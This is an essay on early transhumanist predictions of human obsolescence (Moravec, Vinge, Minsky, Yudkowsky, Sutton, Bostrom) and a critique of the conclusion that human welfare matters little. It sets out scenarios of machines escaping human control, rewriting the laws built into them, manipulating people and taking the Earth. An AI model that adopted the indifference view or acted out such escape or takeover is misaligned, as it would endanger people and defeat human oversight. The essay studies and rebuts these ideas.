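# Human Obsolescence in Early Transhumanist Writing and the Case for Indifference to Human Welfare

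## What the early writers predicted and the conclusion some of them drew

Transhumanism is the view that people should use technology to overcome basic human limits such as ageing, death and limited intelligence. Many transhumanists look forward to posthumans, beings descended from humans or built by them, with abilities far beyond those of any present human. In the 1980s and 1990s, several well-known writers in or near the movement predicted that posthuman or machine minds would inevitably supersede human beings (the obsolescence claim). Some of them then concluded that human survival, or the welfare of the people who live through the change, matters little (the indifference conclusion).

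Events will confirm or refute the prediction that humans will become obsolete, but no event could confirm the conclusion that we should be indifferent to human welfare, because that is a judgment about what deserves our concern. Everyone now alive will die, yet nobody treats that as a reason to close hospitals. To get from the prediction to indifference, a writer needs a further premise, and the writers of this period supplied different ones, often in a metaphor or a passing phrase.

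### The writers and their forecasts

The idea that humans might become obsolete is older than the transhumanist movement. In *The World, the Flesh & the Devil* (1929), the crystallographer J. D. Bernal gave "about an even chance" to the rise of virtually a new species. He imagined scientists and like-minded people, perhaps a tenth of the world's population, rebuilding their bodies and leaving for space. From one point of view, he wrote, they would leave humanity behind; from another, "the humanity that counts" would have changed as a whole, a phrase that adds a value judgment to the prediction. The remainder might face extinction or live on in a "human zoo" without knowing it.

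Hans Moravec, who directed a mobile-robot laboratory at Carnegie Mellon University, gave the forecast its best-known form in *Mind Children* (1988). He argued that humans pass on both genes and culture, and that culture changes much faster but has so far needed human bodies to carry it. Once machines can maintain, reproduce and improve themselves without help, culture will no longer need human bodies, and our DNA "will find itself out of a job". By then, he wrote, the human race will have been "swept away by the tide of cultural change". Moravec denied that this amounted to oblivion, because the machines replacing humanity would be its own offspring, its "mind children". From his calculations of computer power, he expected machines to equal the human brain within a few decades.

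In *After Life* (1989), which he adapted from the book, Moravec complained that a long life would lose much of its point if people spent it listening to ultra-intelligent machines explain their discoveries in baby-talk. He proposed uploading, which means copying or transferring a person's mind from the brain to a computer. In the operation he described, a robot surgeon scans the top layer of a conscious patient's brain and writes a program that imitates it. The patient presses a button to switch between the program and the living tissue until satisfied that nothing feels different. The surgeon then cuts the tissue away and repeats the process on each layer below, until the skull is empty and the mind runs on the machine. The old body dies, and the patient wakes in a new one, able to think a thousand times faster and to keep backup copies.

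Moravec did not expect this patient to remain the same person for long. Copies would merge their memories, with each other and with strangers, until most of what a mind remembered had happened to somebody else. So people would survive uploading but lose some of what made them individuals. Some people still hope for it. The Guardian's *Are 'mind children' the future of reproduction?* (2026) opens with a Silicon Valley dinner where, in one guest's paraphrase, the host marvelled that his generation was the last that would need to think about biological procreation, because people could upload themselves instead.

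In *Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and science-fiction author Vernor Vinge (1993) used "Singularity" for the point at which technology creates greater-than-human intelligence and "our old models must be discarded and a new reality rules". John von Neumann had spoken of an approaching "singularity" decades earlier, but Vinge took him to mean ordinary progress speeding up. Vinge considered superhuman intellect the essence of the Singularity. Such minds would drive further progress, including the design of still better minds, and extrapolation from human affairs would stop working. This could happen if a computer became superhumanly intelligent, if a large network together with its users did, if people worked so closely with computers that the pair counted as superhuman, or if biologists improved the brain itself. He wrote that he would be surprised if it happened before 2005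 or after 2030.

A superintelligence is a mind far more capable than any human in almost every field. Vinge warned against picturing it as a fast human. He called a human-like mind running at high speed "weak superhumanity." Strong superhumanity would be different in kind. To illustrate the difference, he asked whether a thousand years of a dog's life, run very fast, would produce any human insight.

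Vinge thought the outcome mattered. If nobody could prevent or confine the Singularity, he wrote, the posthuman era might be "pretty bad". The human race might go physically extinct, and perhaps more frightening, humanlike minds might survive only as parts inside larger machines. The best he could ask for was that humans become their own successors and that anyone who stayed unaltered be treated kindly. He thought competition made the Singularity unstoppable if it was possible at all, but he insisted that people had "the freedom to establish initial conditions". He came closer to indifference near the end, where he suggested that the new era would be too different to fit the classical frame of good and evil, but he added that certain notions of ethics would still apply.

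Marvin Minsky, a founder of artificial intelligence research at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, observed in *Will Robots Inherit the Earth?* (1994) that centuries of better health care had not extended the maximum human life span, which seemed to stop near 115 years. He proposed replacing worn-out body parts, and eventually every part of the brain, using nanotechnology, the construction of materials and machines atom by atom. Replacement brains could also run faster. To a mind working a million times faster than ours, half a minute might seem as long as a year. Minsky granted that "we'll be making ourselves into machines", but he saw no sense in dividing the future into "us" and "them". He concluded that robots would inherit the Earth and that they would be our children. When he presented these ideas to several groups, at least three quarters of his listeners seemed to feel that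 human lives were already too long, which he found worrisome.

Much of the argument took place on the mailing list of the Extropians, a transhumanist circle around Max More. The list drew people with very different hopes for the future. In September 1998 it hosted two weeks of open debate on Vinge's idea, after Robin Hanson, now an economist at George Mason University, had invited comments from 34 people and received them from thirteen, as he recounts in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*. During the debate Hanson (1998), in *Singularity*, relayed Vinge's own summary of his position. Vinge thought superhuman intelligence looked plausible if technical progress continued, and that progress after it would be harder to understand than anything before. He added that the form of the posthuman world was otherwise "not at all specified or restricted". The Singularity as he defined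 it could therefore turn out well or badly for humans.

Members of the list often called superintelligent minds "Powers", and they disagreed about whether to hasten their creation. Early in 1999 Eliezer Yudkowsky, then a teenager, argued that AI Powers were not certain to be more hostile than Powers that had started out human, and that "I really don't think we can afford to be choosy". Den Otter (1999), in *Re: Yudkowsky's AI (again)*, replied that people must be choosy, and that a rational person would delay the Singularity at almost any cost until he could transcend. Another member thought this impractical, since the first uploads would be expensive. More called himself "something of a Singularity skeptic" and expected "a powerful swell, rather than a sudden spike", in a message quoted by Stross (2001) in *Re: The non-existence of posthumans*.

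Descriptions of the group tended to understate these differences. Goertzel (2000), in *The Extropian Creed*, wrote that the Extropians wanted to get rid of governments, moral strictures and "eventually humanity itself". This has some merit as an account of where some of their ideas might lead, but it is a poor description of what den Otter wanted, since his main concern was to be part of that future himself.

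### The steps from forecast to verdict

The full argument is a reconstruction, because few of these writers held every part of it. It runs like this:

1. Posthuman or machine minds will inevitably supersede human beings.
2. These successors continue us, as children continue their parents.
3. The successors are worth more than we are, or they will know better than we do what has worth.
4. The long run, which belongs to the successors, outweighs the present.

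Therefore human survival, or the welfare of the people alive during the change, matters little.

If humans will be superseded whatever anyone does, that alone supports resignation at most. Resistance may be futile, but how it happens and who gets hurt remain open. The idea that our successors continue us is meant to remove the sense of loss. It has some force, since most parents hope their children will outlive them, but few would agree to die sooner for their children's sake.

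The case for indifference depends more on the successors' greater worth than on their kinship with us. A reader who accepts that they would be worth more may not care whether they are related to us, since a superior species from another star would be just as good a replacement. The appeal to the long run then addresses the possibility that the change will be dreadful for those who live through it, by weighing their lifetimes against millions of years of something better.

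Vinge accepted the forecast, provided that superhuman intelligence was possible, but very little else on the list. Moravec argued for both inevitability and continuity. Minsky argued mostly for continuity, since in his view the people and the machines are the same individuals at different stages of repair. Yudkowsky argued that a superintelligence would know better. In Yudkowsky (1999), *Re: IA vs. AI*, he put his own knowledge of "what really matters" at "zip", and everyone else's at zip plus a lot of mistaken preconceptions. On that view, nobody had grounds to argue with a superintelligence about it. This argument is very different from Moravec's picture of proud parents, and refuting one would not refute the other.

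### Three conclusions under one name

The conclusion also varies in strength. Someone may hold that human extinction is acceptable, that it is desirable, or that the suffering of living people is unimportant. Supporters and critics often treat these as the same claim, although a person can believe any one of them and deny the others.

In that same message of August 1999, Yudkowsky distinguished accepting human extinction from wanting it. If Moravec ever called for human extinction, or tried to build that aim into the earliest AIs, Yudkowsky would "move against him", and he would do the same to anyone who insisted on human survival regardless of the consequences. He would accept whatever a superintelligence decided, even human extinction, and he refused to fix the answer in advance either way.

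Moravec came closer to such a wish in *Superhumanism* (1995), an interview with the science-fiction writer Charles Platt for *Wired*. "Do we really want more of what we have now?" he asked. "More millennia of the same old human soap opera?" Yet when Platt spoke of "our demise", Moravec rejected the word. He said the robots would be "a continuation of us", and would no more mean our extinction than a new generation of children means the extinction of its parents. Elon University's record of the interview nonetheless describes *Mind Children* as predicting the "extinction of humans". Whether that description is fair depends on the disputed question of whether robots count as "us".

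Moravec's forecasts also shifted. In *The Universal Robot* (1991), he predicted that machines would expand into the rest of the universe while "meek humans" inherited the Earth, which would be a nature preserve subsidized from space. By 1995, he was telling Platt that machines evolving in space would eventually want the Earth too, and that he did not think humanity would last long after that.

The evidence on whether Moravec cared about human suffering is mixed. He expected the takeover to be "swift and painless", which suggests that he thought pain mattered. But when Platt asked about the rights of people who disliked this kind of progress, he answered that "they'll get used to it" and pointed to the astronomical wealth they would enjoy. The reply was brusque and did not address their rights. Still, he was predicting that people would be well off, not saying that their misery would count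 for nothing. According to Platt, Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, complained that *Mind Children* was as dangerous as *Mein Kampf*. That comparison would suit a writer who wanted people dead or did not mind their pain. Moravec's recorded words do not show either attitude, though they do show that he was remarkably untroubled by the prospect that there would be no more people.

The philosopher Émile Torres distinguishes going extinct, the process by which humanity ends, from being extinct, the later state in which it no longer exists. Suppose everyone on Earth freely decides to have no children, and the last person dies peacefully of old age about a century from now. Now suppose instead that a plague kills everyone next week. Both cases end in a world without humans. Someone who sees nothing bad in such a world can still regard the plague as the worst disaster in history, because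 it kills more than eight billion people, nearly all of whom wanted to go on living. The peaceful ending is also regrettable to anyone who thinks a world without humans is a terrible loss.

Most of the early writers' arguments address whether human extinction would leave the universe worse off. If the machines are our children, or are worth more than we are, then perhaps a universe with them and without us is no worse. That does not settle what anyone may do to the people who are alive when the change comes. Moravec's "swift and painless" does concern the process, but Platt gives a weak reason for it. He says the machines would be so far beyond human understanding that we would not know what had happened to us, but people who die without seeing it coming still lose the rest of their lives.

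## The claim that human supersession is inevitable

Of the writers who expected machines to supersede people, Moravec made the argument that is easiest to check, because he put numbers on it. He began with the retina, the sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Among other things, it detects edges and movement in an image, which engineers had also programmed computers to do. The retina does this for about a million small patches of the image, roughly ten times a second. Moravec explained in *Rise of the Robots*, a 1999 magazine article, that an efficient robot-vision program needs at least a hundred instructions for each detection. Multiplying the three figures shows that a computer would need to run about a billion instructions a second to match a retina.

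*The Age of Robots* (Moravec, 1993) puts the computing power of the whole brain at about ten thousand times that of a retina, or ten trillion operations a second. Computing power had grown a thousandfold every twenty years for most of the century, which is a doubling about every two years. According to *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998), a thousand dollars in 1990 bought a computer that could execute a million instructions a second (1 MIPS), one ten-millionth of the brain estimate. At Moravec's rate of growth, a thousand-dollar computer would match the brain about 47 years later, in about 2037.

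The weak point is the step from retina to brain, which assumes that the rest of the brain does about as much computing for its size as the retina, and that somebody can write programs for everything else a brain does that are as efficient as a well-tuned edge detector. Moravec's own figures leave the multiplier uncertain. The neuron counts he gave in 1998 imply that the brain is equivalent to a thousand retinas, while the volumes imply a hundred thousand. As a second check, he cited Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. He rated its computing power at a thirtieth of his estimate for the brain, and thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. But nobody had measured how much of his brainpower Kasparov could apply, so the agreement between the two figures is weak support for the estimate.

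When growth is exponential, even a large error in the estimate of the brain's computing power moves the forecast date little. If computers double in power every two years, a hundredfold error shifts the date by about thirteen years. Anyone who rejects Moravec's hardware forecast has to argue that growth will stop or that computing power is the wrong thing to measure.

He knew that fast hardware would not think by itself. He expected robotics to supply the software by retracing the evolution of animal minds, in four generations of "universal" robots, each able to do many different jobs. The processing power he thought they would need went up between 1993 and 1999:

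| Generation | Due by | What it adds | MIPS needed (1993) | MIPS needed (1999) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2010 | Gets around, finds and handles everyday objects | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Second | 2020 | Learns from its own successes and failures | 30,000 | 100,000 |
| Third | 2030 | Rehearses tasks in a simulation of its surroundings | 1,000,000 | 5,000,000 |
| Fourth | 2040 | Reasons about the world as a person does | 3,000,000 | 100,000,000 |

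Moravec's estimate of the computing power needed for a human-level robot rose more than thirtyfold in six years, but his predicted date stayed at 2040. *Robot Predictions Evolution* (Moravec, 2004), a short history of his forecasts, gives most of the explanation. Moravec says he switched from comparing the neuron counts of the brain and retina to comparing their volumes, because brain neurons tend to be much larger, and that this raised his estimate for the brain from ten trillion operations a second to a hundred trillion. Meanwhile, the price of computing had begun to fall faster, which roughly offset the increase.

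### The dates he missed and the robots of 2026

By then Moravec had already postponed the date twice. In 1974 he estimated that the brain performs one trillion operations a second, and thought that a project on the scale of the Apollo programme could reach that speed in about ten years by linking a million microprocessors. Colleagues found the estimate horribly pessimistic. His adviser John McCarthy, one of the founders of the field, believed that existing computers were already fast enough and that only theoretical breakthroughs were missing. By the end of the decade no such project was in sight, and Moravec predicted that it would take another twenty years, using a supercomputer instead. In the mid-1980s he moved the date to 2020 or 2030.

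In 1995 he told Platt that he had made "some overoptimistic assumptions" in these early forecasts, but in 2004 he presented them as conditional on money that never came. Either way, he was forecasting what people would pay for as well as what machines could do, and he got the spending wrong.

Moravec's later hardware forecast has held up well. He expected a thousand-dollar machine to perform about a hundred trillion operations a second by about 2030. Nvidia's RTX 5090, a gaming graphics card released in 2025 at a list price of $1,999, performs about that many arithmetic operations a second, though only on work that splits into many similar pieces.

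Human-sized robots were supposed to be vacuuming, dusting and taking out the garbage by 2010, and they are badly late. In October 2026, Frandino (2026), in *Can a humanoid robot clean your house?*, reported for Reuters on a San Francisco company that is betting humanoids can cope with cluttered homes, where earlier automation struggled. The full title of The Conversation's *Humanoid robots can sprint and box* (2026) names laundry as the real test. Newman (2026), in *14 Reasons Robotics is Hard*, observes that nearly all visible AI progress has come in work that can be done inside a computer, and that robots remain mostly confined to test facilities and demonstration videos. He warns that such a video may show the only success in a hundred attempts.

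Sales of humanoid robots are growing quickly from a low base. Modern Robotics' *What is a humanoid robot?* (2026) cites an estimate of 16,500 humanoids shipped worldwide in the third quarter of 2026, up 347 percent on a year earlier, which implies fewer than 4,000 in the same quarter of 2025. Most humanoids today are used for research, display or early factory and warehouse work. Moravec had expected sales in the hundreds of thousands once a customer could take a robot out of its box, show it a job and trust it not to do anything silly.

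Moravec's schedule for successive generations of robots put moving and handling objects first and humanlike reasoning last, in the 2030s, but AI systems were proving research-level theorems and writing software before anyone could buy a robot that reliably tidies a kitchen. The schedule is odd because Moravec himself had explained why reasoning might come first. Seeing and moving evolved over hundreds of millions of years and abstract thought over very little time, so the things people find easy are the hard ones to build. In 1998 he pictured human abilities as a landscape that a flood is slowly covering, with arithmetic in the lowlands, theorem proving in the foothills, and locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction at the peaks. Machines have gained these abilities in roughly that order, though they learned conversation sooner than his picture suggests.

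He misjudged how machine intelligence would develop. He thought reasoning programs would need a robot's model of the physical world before they could understand much about it, and that robotics would therefore make the fastest progress on the hardest problems. The systems of the 2020s instead learned mainly from text. Despite this mistake about method, his forecast that machines will match people at most mental work looks considerably stronger in 2026 than it did in 1988, even though the robot housekeeper he expected by 2010 has not arrived.

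### From capable machines to displaced people

Even if machines equaled people at everything, people could still own them, run the governments and decide what happens. To predict that machines would displace people, Moravec therefore needed a second forecast, about economics and politics, and its numbers are much vaguer than those in his forecast of machine capability.

The argument starts with competition between firms. Machines replace clerks, then engineers, then managers, and companies that keep slower, more expensive humans lose business to those that don't. In 1993 Moravec expected human owners to survive this, because shareholders keep their shares even if they can no longer do useful work. By 1999 he expected companies "without any human employees or investors at all".

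Moravec expected that people would keep the vote, and with it the power to tax the companies and live on the proceeds. They would also build human rights and antitrust rules into each automated company's goals, so that it would have no desire to cheat, and "police" clauses would oblige law-abiding companies to act together against a rogue. Even in this comfortable period, Moravec foresaw some loss of control. To win customers, companies would build detailed models of human psychology and steer people with subtle cues, "like adults redirecting toddlers".

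Next the firms move into space. They need enormous experiments to stay ahead of their rivals, but large or dangerous plants on Earth attract high taxes. Space offers sunlight, raw material and no nearby residents. A small "seed" colony lands on an asteroid, builds itself up from what it finds there, and sends designs home. People still control the colony through its parent company.

Then the parent company goes bankrupt, leaving its research division alone in space with no owner or supervisor. Moravec described the result to Platt as "self-sustaining, superintelligent wildlife". These machines can redesign themselves, including the laws their makers built in. They compete for matter and energy, and in the 1993 version any that fall behind their neighbours are likely to be eaten. He added that humans who waited too long on Earth before converting themselves into machines and joining in might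 routinely meet the same fate. By 1995, his scenario included the machines returning for the Earth itself.

Most links in this chain are decisions that somebody could make differently. Voters could require every off-world plant to shut down when its parent fails, or refuse to license self-copying plants at all. Moravec himself proposed widening the police clauses into a planetary defence. The best reply on his behalf is that the machines need to escape a ban only once, which seems likely with thousands of firms over centuries. That is a serious reply, but it shows only that the danger would persist. Whether the danger would defeat every defence depends on how good the defences are, which Moravec had no way to estimate.

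Moravec also gave reasons to expect the escaped machines to behave well. He thought a reputation for decency would be very valuable among beings that live forever and remember everyone they deal with, and that former companies would probably keep much of their old corporate law. If that is right, it is not obvious why they would take the Earth from the people on it, as he also expected, and he did not reconcile the two expectations. Perhaps the machines' decency would extend only to those with something to trade.

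### Sutton's shorter argument

Richard Sutton, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta who received the Turing Award in 2025, reaches a similar conclusion without bankrupt companies or asteroids. In a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he gave four premises:

1. No government or organization gives humanity a single, dominant view of how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
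3. They will not stop at human-level intelligence and will go on to superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent agents around will gain resources and power.

He concluded that succession "to digital intelligence or augmented humans" is inevitable. Patel accepted all four premises and the conclusion.

The second premise looks more plausible every year. The first, that there is no world government, is true today, but Sutton's argument needs it to stay true and to imply that nobody can stop superintelligence. Governments can agree on one narrow prohibition without agreeing about anything else. In 1987, during the Cold War, they agreed to cut production of the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, and they later agreed to end it almost entirely. That was easier than a ban on superintelligence would be, because industry found affordable substitutes for those chemicals, and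 a country that gave up superintelligence would worry about rivals that had not. Still, it shows that a ban doesn't require a world government. Sutton's third premise, that researchers will go past human level, depends on the first, because they will do so only if nobody prevents them.

The fourth premise is much less obvious among humans than between humans and chimpanzees, since the cleverest people often work for somebody else. Power also depends a good deal on property, armies and institutions, and Sutton remarked in the same conversation that most people have no influence over who controls the atom bombs. A large enough gap in intelligence might outweigh these factors, as it did with the chimpanzees. Even so, an agent can gain resources without gaining all of them, and the premise leaves open where the process ends.

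Sutton's conclusion is also milder than the word "succession" suggests. He counts augmented humans as successors, so he would be right if our great-grandchildren ran the world with the help of implants. He also allowed that the outcomes could be good, less good or bad. His argument may well be sound, but it fits so many futures that it does very little to show whether anyone living now has a reason to object.

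### How inevitable it is

Both men also made statements that are hard to reconcile with inevitability. Sutton told Patel that change should be "voluntary rather than imposed on people". Moravec told Platt that people like himself were "mosquitoes pushing at a rolling boulder" and that progress is inflicted on everyone. But when Platt pressed him about people who disliked this, Moravec said he was only proposing to give them a choice, such as whether to buy a housecleaning robot. If people are free to refuse, that raises the question of what happens if they do.

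The two statements can both be true if each choice is free but nobody chooses the combined result. A household buys a robot or a firm replaces its managers for good reasons, and those that hold back lose out to those that don't. Together, these choices can produce a world that few people would have voted for. This seems to me the best case for inevitability, because it doesn't require a law of history, only competition and the lack of anyone able to stop the process.

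Moravec did not claim the result was certain. When Platt objected that a second set of rules to catch robots that break the first set still seemed unstable, Moravec agreed that "it is unstable." He said everything would depend on how people made the machines and the corporate laws that controlled them, and that this would be the most important thing humanity ever did. Platt also reports that Moravec called his projection at least 50 percent probable, which leaves a great deal of room for human effort. His forecast gave him a reason to take extreme care during the change, which is close to the opposite of indifference.

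In April 1999 Lyle Burkhead asked whether the Singularity would happen regardless of what any particular person did, or whether it might fail to happen. "Absolutely contingent," Yudkowsky replied in *Re: LIST: Singularitarians*. "Eat the planet with grey goo, and no Singularity." (Grey goo is a runaway mass of self-copying microscopic machines.) But he thought the Singularity would eventually occur unless every human being died, and that without a Singularity someone would eventually destroy the planet. This belief was one of his reasons for haste. It is also a kind of inevitability, since it allows only two outcomes, the Singularity or extinction.

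This claim depends mostly on the word "eventually". If, for illustration, the chance of someone building a superintelligence were 1 percent every year, there would be about a 37 percent chance that nobody had done it after a century, and less than a 1 percent chance after five centuries. But if the yearly chance started at 1 percent and halved every ten years, because people got better at preventing it, the chance that it never happened would be about 82 percent. The same reasoning applies to the chance of someone blowing up the planet. One of Yudkowsky's two outcomes is therefore inevitable only if no civilization can keep reducing both risks, and he gave no argument for that in his message.

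In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), the philosopher Nick Bostrom, then at Oxford, argued against the comfortable belief that evolution tends towards higher and more valuable forms of life. Competition selects for whatever survives and multiplies. In the past this happened to produce humans, who enjoy music and fall in love, but nothing guarantees that it will keep producing such creatures once minds can be copied and edited.

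He described two ways it could go wrong. In the first, people have uploaded themselves, and uploads find it efficient to hand over one mental task after another to specialized modules that do it better, much as a company contracts out its payroll. If the modules can work without consciousness, it may disappear. The result could be a civilization of great complexity and intelligence in which no being has a welfare. In the second, minds stay conscious but lose everything that makes consciousness worth having. Humour, play and art may have survived in humans partly because they advertise health and wit to potential mates and allies. If future minds can prove their abilities using fewer resources, those that spend time on such things will lose out to those that only work.

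Moravec relied on the same process but expected the opposite result. He told Platt that competition in space would squeeze out mere dead-matter activity until "almost everything that happens is meaningful". He never explained why competition should favour meaning over efficiency, and Bostrom's examples show how activity could be efficient without being meaningful. This is awkward for anyone who welcomes supersession on the grounds that the winners will deserve to win. The argument for inevitability is that the fittest competitors will prevail, and a mind can be very fit without enjoying anything.

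Bostrom did not regard either outcome as inevitable. He considered coordination as a remedy, through what he called a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making power at the highest level. That could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship, a superintelligent machine, or even a moral code so widely shared that it enforced itself. A singleton could change which minds flourish, for instance by taxing those that care only about multiplying and supporting those that live as we would want them to. It could also keep Yudkowsky's yearly risks falling.

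A singleton would have dangers of its own, since a bad one might be impossible to remove, and humanity has never come close to building a good one. So the possibility of coordination does not make supersession unlikely. Someone could reasonably predict that people will fail to coordinate and that machines will take over as a result. But people would be failing at something they could have done, so the prediction gives them a reason to try harder.

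### What a true forecast would leave open

Even if the sceptics are wrong at every point and supersession is as certain as Moravec's boulder made it sound, that would not make it acceptable. In a Wall Street Journal essay excerpted in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, the interviewer asks Sutton whether he would be at peace with AIs wiping out humanity. Sutton replies that most species go extinct eventually, then adds that if humans really were holding the universe back from being the best it could be, "I think it would be OK". His remark about extinction is a forecast and does not answer the question. He answers it only by relying on a claim about what would make the universe better, and none of his four premises contains such a claim.

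Even if human supersession were inevitable, that would not make it good or excuse anyone for causing it. A woman of forty is more certain that she will die than anyone has ever been that robots will replace humans. She rightly takes this into account when she writes a will and does not save for the year 2300. But the certainty of her death does not make it good, and someone who killed her could not defend himself in court by saying that she was mortal anyway.

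Similarly, if supersession were certain, some efforts would be pointless, chiefly trying to prevent it forever. There would still be reason to delay it, since even a one-year delay could add eight billion years of human life.

A defender of the indifference conclusion may object that the comparison with death is unfair, because a dead woman leaves nothing in her place, while humanity would leave magnificent successors. That may be true, but the argument then depends on the successors' value rather than their inevitability, and that value would count just as much if creating them were optional.

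## The claim that machine successors would be our children

Moravec wanted people to see the end of biological humanity as they would see the death of a grandmother who leaves children and grandchildren. Her death does not make her family extinct, and if the machines are our children, they will carry on our family after us.

Easton (1999), in *The Reference Library*, a review column in the science-fiction magazine *Analog*, summarized Moravec's argument for calling robots our children. It holds that robots come from our minds as children come from our bodies, and since our minds are what make us most distinctively human, the robots are our children "in the more important sense". An earlier *New Yorker* review by Leithauser (1989), *No Loyalty to DNA*, read Moravec as asking readers to redraw the tree of life from its roots, so that its main division would no longer be between plants and animals.

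In *Robots Inherit Human Minds*, Moravec (1994) wrote that humanity will have either produced "a worthy successor" or "transformed itself into something quite new", depending on your point of view. These are different events, because humanity would still be there if it had transformed itself, but not if a successor had taken over from it. Some of Moravec's arguments support one description and some the other, and it is easy to lose track of which.

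### What the machines would inherit

Moravec calls the machines our successors mainly because he thinks culture will pass from people to machines. He told Platt that the early robots would "learn everything they know from us" and that their goals and methods would imitate ours. In Platt's account, the machines of the far future would develop from this early programming as a child grows from its parents' DNA, so they ought to keep many of our priorities and values.

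The claim that machines would inherit human culture has proved surprisingly accurate, since language models learn from more human writing than anyone could read in a lifetime. But a machine can know what people value without valuing it, just as a con man can understand his victims' hopes without caring about them. A machine can also share people's values without caring about the people. Two brothers who both want the family farm fight because they share a goal. If machines want land and energy as humans do, the resemblance will not help humans, because both will be competing for the same resources.

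Moravec described how values might last. He supposed that each machine in space would divide its mind into a detailed design, which it would change often, and a "constitution" of general principles, which it would hardly ever change. Constitutions would still change occasionally, by accident or after long study, and machines with more effective ones would become more numerous. Concern for human beings would therefore survive only if it helped the machines that had it compete, or at least did not hold them back. The laws that people had built into the machines would also matter less, since they would seldom apply far from Earth.

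In *Artificial Intelligence and Human Nature* (*The New Atlantis*, 2003), an essay on what its subtitle calls "the project to make human beings extinct", the political scientist Charles Rubin considered the hope that something human would persist in the machines, much as some people believe a "reptilian brain" persists in humans. Rubin replied that we have old parts because evolution builds haphazardly on what is already there. Machines that design themselves could choose what to keep, and the enthusiasts' own complaints about human nature would give the machines little reason to keep much of it. He asked why "prey" was not a likelier label than "parent" for humans once they had lost the competition with machines.

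This shows that the machines could discard what they inherit, but not that they would want to. Someone who values kindness has a reason not to remove it from himself, because he can foresee how he would then behave. Much therefore depends on what the machines care about when they first become able to rewrite themselves, and we cannot infer that from the fact that they learned from us.

Moravec confidently told Platt that machine successors would at least be curious about us, for the same reason that people are curious about the origins of life on Earth. The comparison is not encouraging, because biologists who study the origins of life are often very fond of microbes but still kill them when they sterilize their glassware.

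### Moving a person into a machine

Uploading is supposed to create a closer tie than descent, because the machine would be the same person as the human it replaced. According to Platt, Moravec arrived at the idea in high school, when another student insisted that no machine could be truly human. Moravec suggested replacing a person's neurons one at a time with artificial parts that did the same job, and asked at what point the humanness would disappear. In *Mind Children*, he develops this into an imagined operation in which a robot surgeon replaces brain tissue with programs while the patient uses a button to compare the two.

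The argument has two premises:

1. A person survives the replacement of one neuron by a part that does the same job.
2. If a person has survived every replacement so far, they will survive the next.

It follows that a person can survive the replacement of the whole brain. Step-by-step reasoning like this can go wrong, since losing one hair never makes a man bald and yet men go bald. But anyone can see baldness, whereas Moravec's patient walks away talking and joking as before, so if the operation has destroyed something, nobody else can observe the loss.

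Moravec thought nothing important would be missing because he identified a person with the pattern and process in the head and body. The New Atlantis quotes him as saying, "If the pattern is preserved, I am preserved. The rest is jelly." Minsky held a similar view. He rejected brain transplants because the patient would lose the knowledge and processes that make up their identity, but he thought a good enough artificial copy would preserve them.

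He also thought the copy could be fairly rough. Living systems have evolved to be insensitive to most of what happens inside their parts, so an artificial part would only need to have the same important effects on its neighbours. Construction could also be fast, since a million machines that each made a thousand parts a second could build a trillion parts in about 17 minutes.

Minsky based his estimate of how much a person knows on the work of Thomas Landauer of Bell Communications Research, who had reviewed experiments on how well people remember text, pictures and nonsense syllables. Nobody learned more than about two bits a second for long. At twelve hours a day for a hundred years, that comes to about three billion bits, less than a compact disc could hold. But these experiments measured what people can reproduce in a test. Minsky saw no reason why skills such as painting or skiing should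 need much more storage, though he admitted that nobody had a well-founded estimate. A person's temperament may be even harder to measure.

Roger Penrose, a mathematical physicist at Oxford, reviewed *Mind Children* for *The New York Review of Books* in February 1990. He found the surgeon passage horrific and suspected that the patient would not survive. People may be unable to notice the loss of a small piece of the cortex. As the surgeon removes more of the brain, less of the patient remains to notice anything, so awareness could disappear without the patient ever objecting. The button would not reveal the loss, because the program sends the rest of the brain the same signals as the tissue did, and the patient would report no difference whether or not there was one.

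In Penrose's scenario, the patient's word cannot settle the matter. But the scenario also implies that, halfway through the operation, the patient would be alert, reasonable and able to describe a headache in detail, yet largely mistaken about whether he had one. The philosopher David Chalmers later argued that such a person is too strange to be likely.

Penrose's wider complaint was that Moravec had treated a disputed theory of mind as settled. Penrose agreed that if thinking is computation, and the right computation is enough for awareness, people would eventually have to face something like Moravec's future. But the philosopher John Searle held that a computer could imitate a brain without being aware of anything. If so, Penrose wrote, people who gave up their authority and their bodies would leave the planet to "insentient robots". Penrose himself believed that the brain does something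 no computer can do, so computers would never achieve real understanding or intelligence, and humans would continue to guide them.

Penrose's prediction has fared badly. His favourite example of what computers could not have was mathematical insight, and they now prove research-level theorems. One would-be uploader on a nanotechnology newsgroup had welcomed the prediction as testable, writing "if we can build 'em smart, he's wrong". Alan Lovejoy answered in *Re: Review of Penrose's review of Moravec* that we can test behaviour but perhaps not consciousness. He thought an artificial brain that worked on the same principles as a natural one would almost certainly be conscious. Behaving like a person is much weaker evidence of consciousness, so Searle's possibility remains open.

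Moravec's *Publications*, a list of his writings, includes an open letter to Penrose from the same month as the review. He continued the dispute in *Roger Penrose's Gravitonic Brains* (Moravec, 1995), a review of a later Penrose book. He answered Searle in *Letter re. "Hello, HAL"* (Moravec, 1999), sent to *The New York Times*. Searle had imagined a man who carries on an intelligent conversation by following rote rules, without understanding a word of it. Moravec objected that the man would need perhaps 50,000 years of work for each second of talk. Nobody can picture what such a process would be like, so we have good reason to distrust our intuitions about the example, but that does not show that the process would understand anything.

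Copying raises a different difficulty. Suppose the surgeon scans a man's brain without harming it and starts the copy in the next room. She then tells him that his mind has moved safely and that she will now dispose of his body. He would surely object, and he is the person who walked in that morning. Moravec's operation avoids this scene only because the surgeon destroys the tissue as she goes. Someone who believes a person is a pattern can answer that the copy continues the man's life, and that such a continuation is what people should care about, as Derek Parfit argued about similar cases. If so, the man would lose only the few minutes since the scan, which most people would find very hard to believe about themselves.

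Even if uploading works perfectly, it saves only those who upload. If one person in a hundred uploaded, more than eight billion others would still face whatever the machines did next. Under Moravec's terms, anyone who wanted to become a powerful machine would have to renounce their legal standing as a human being, and with it police protection, a subsidized income, the vote and the right to live on Earth. In return they would get enough money to set up a homestead in space. He thought voters might let emigrants leave one copy of themselves behind, "psychologically modified to prefer staying".

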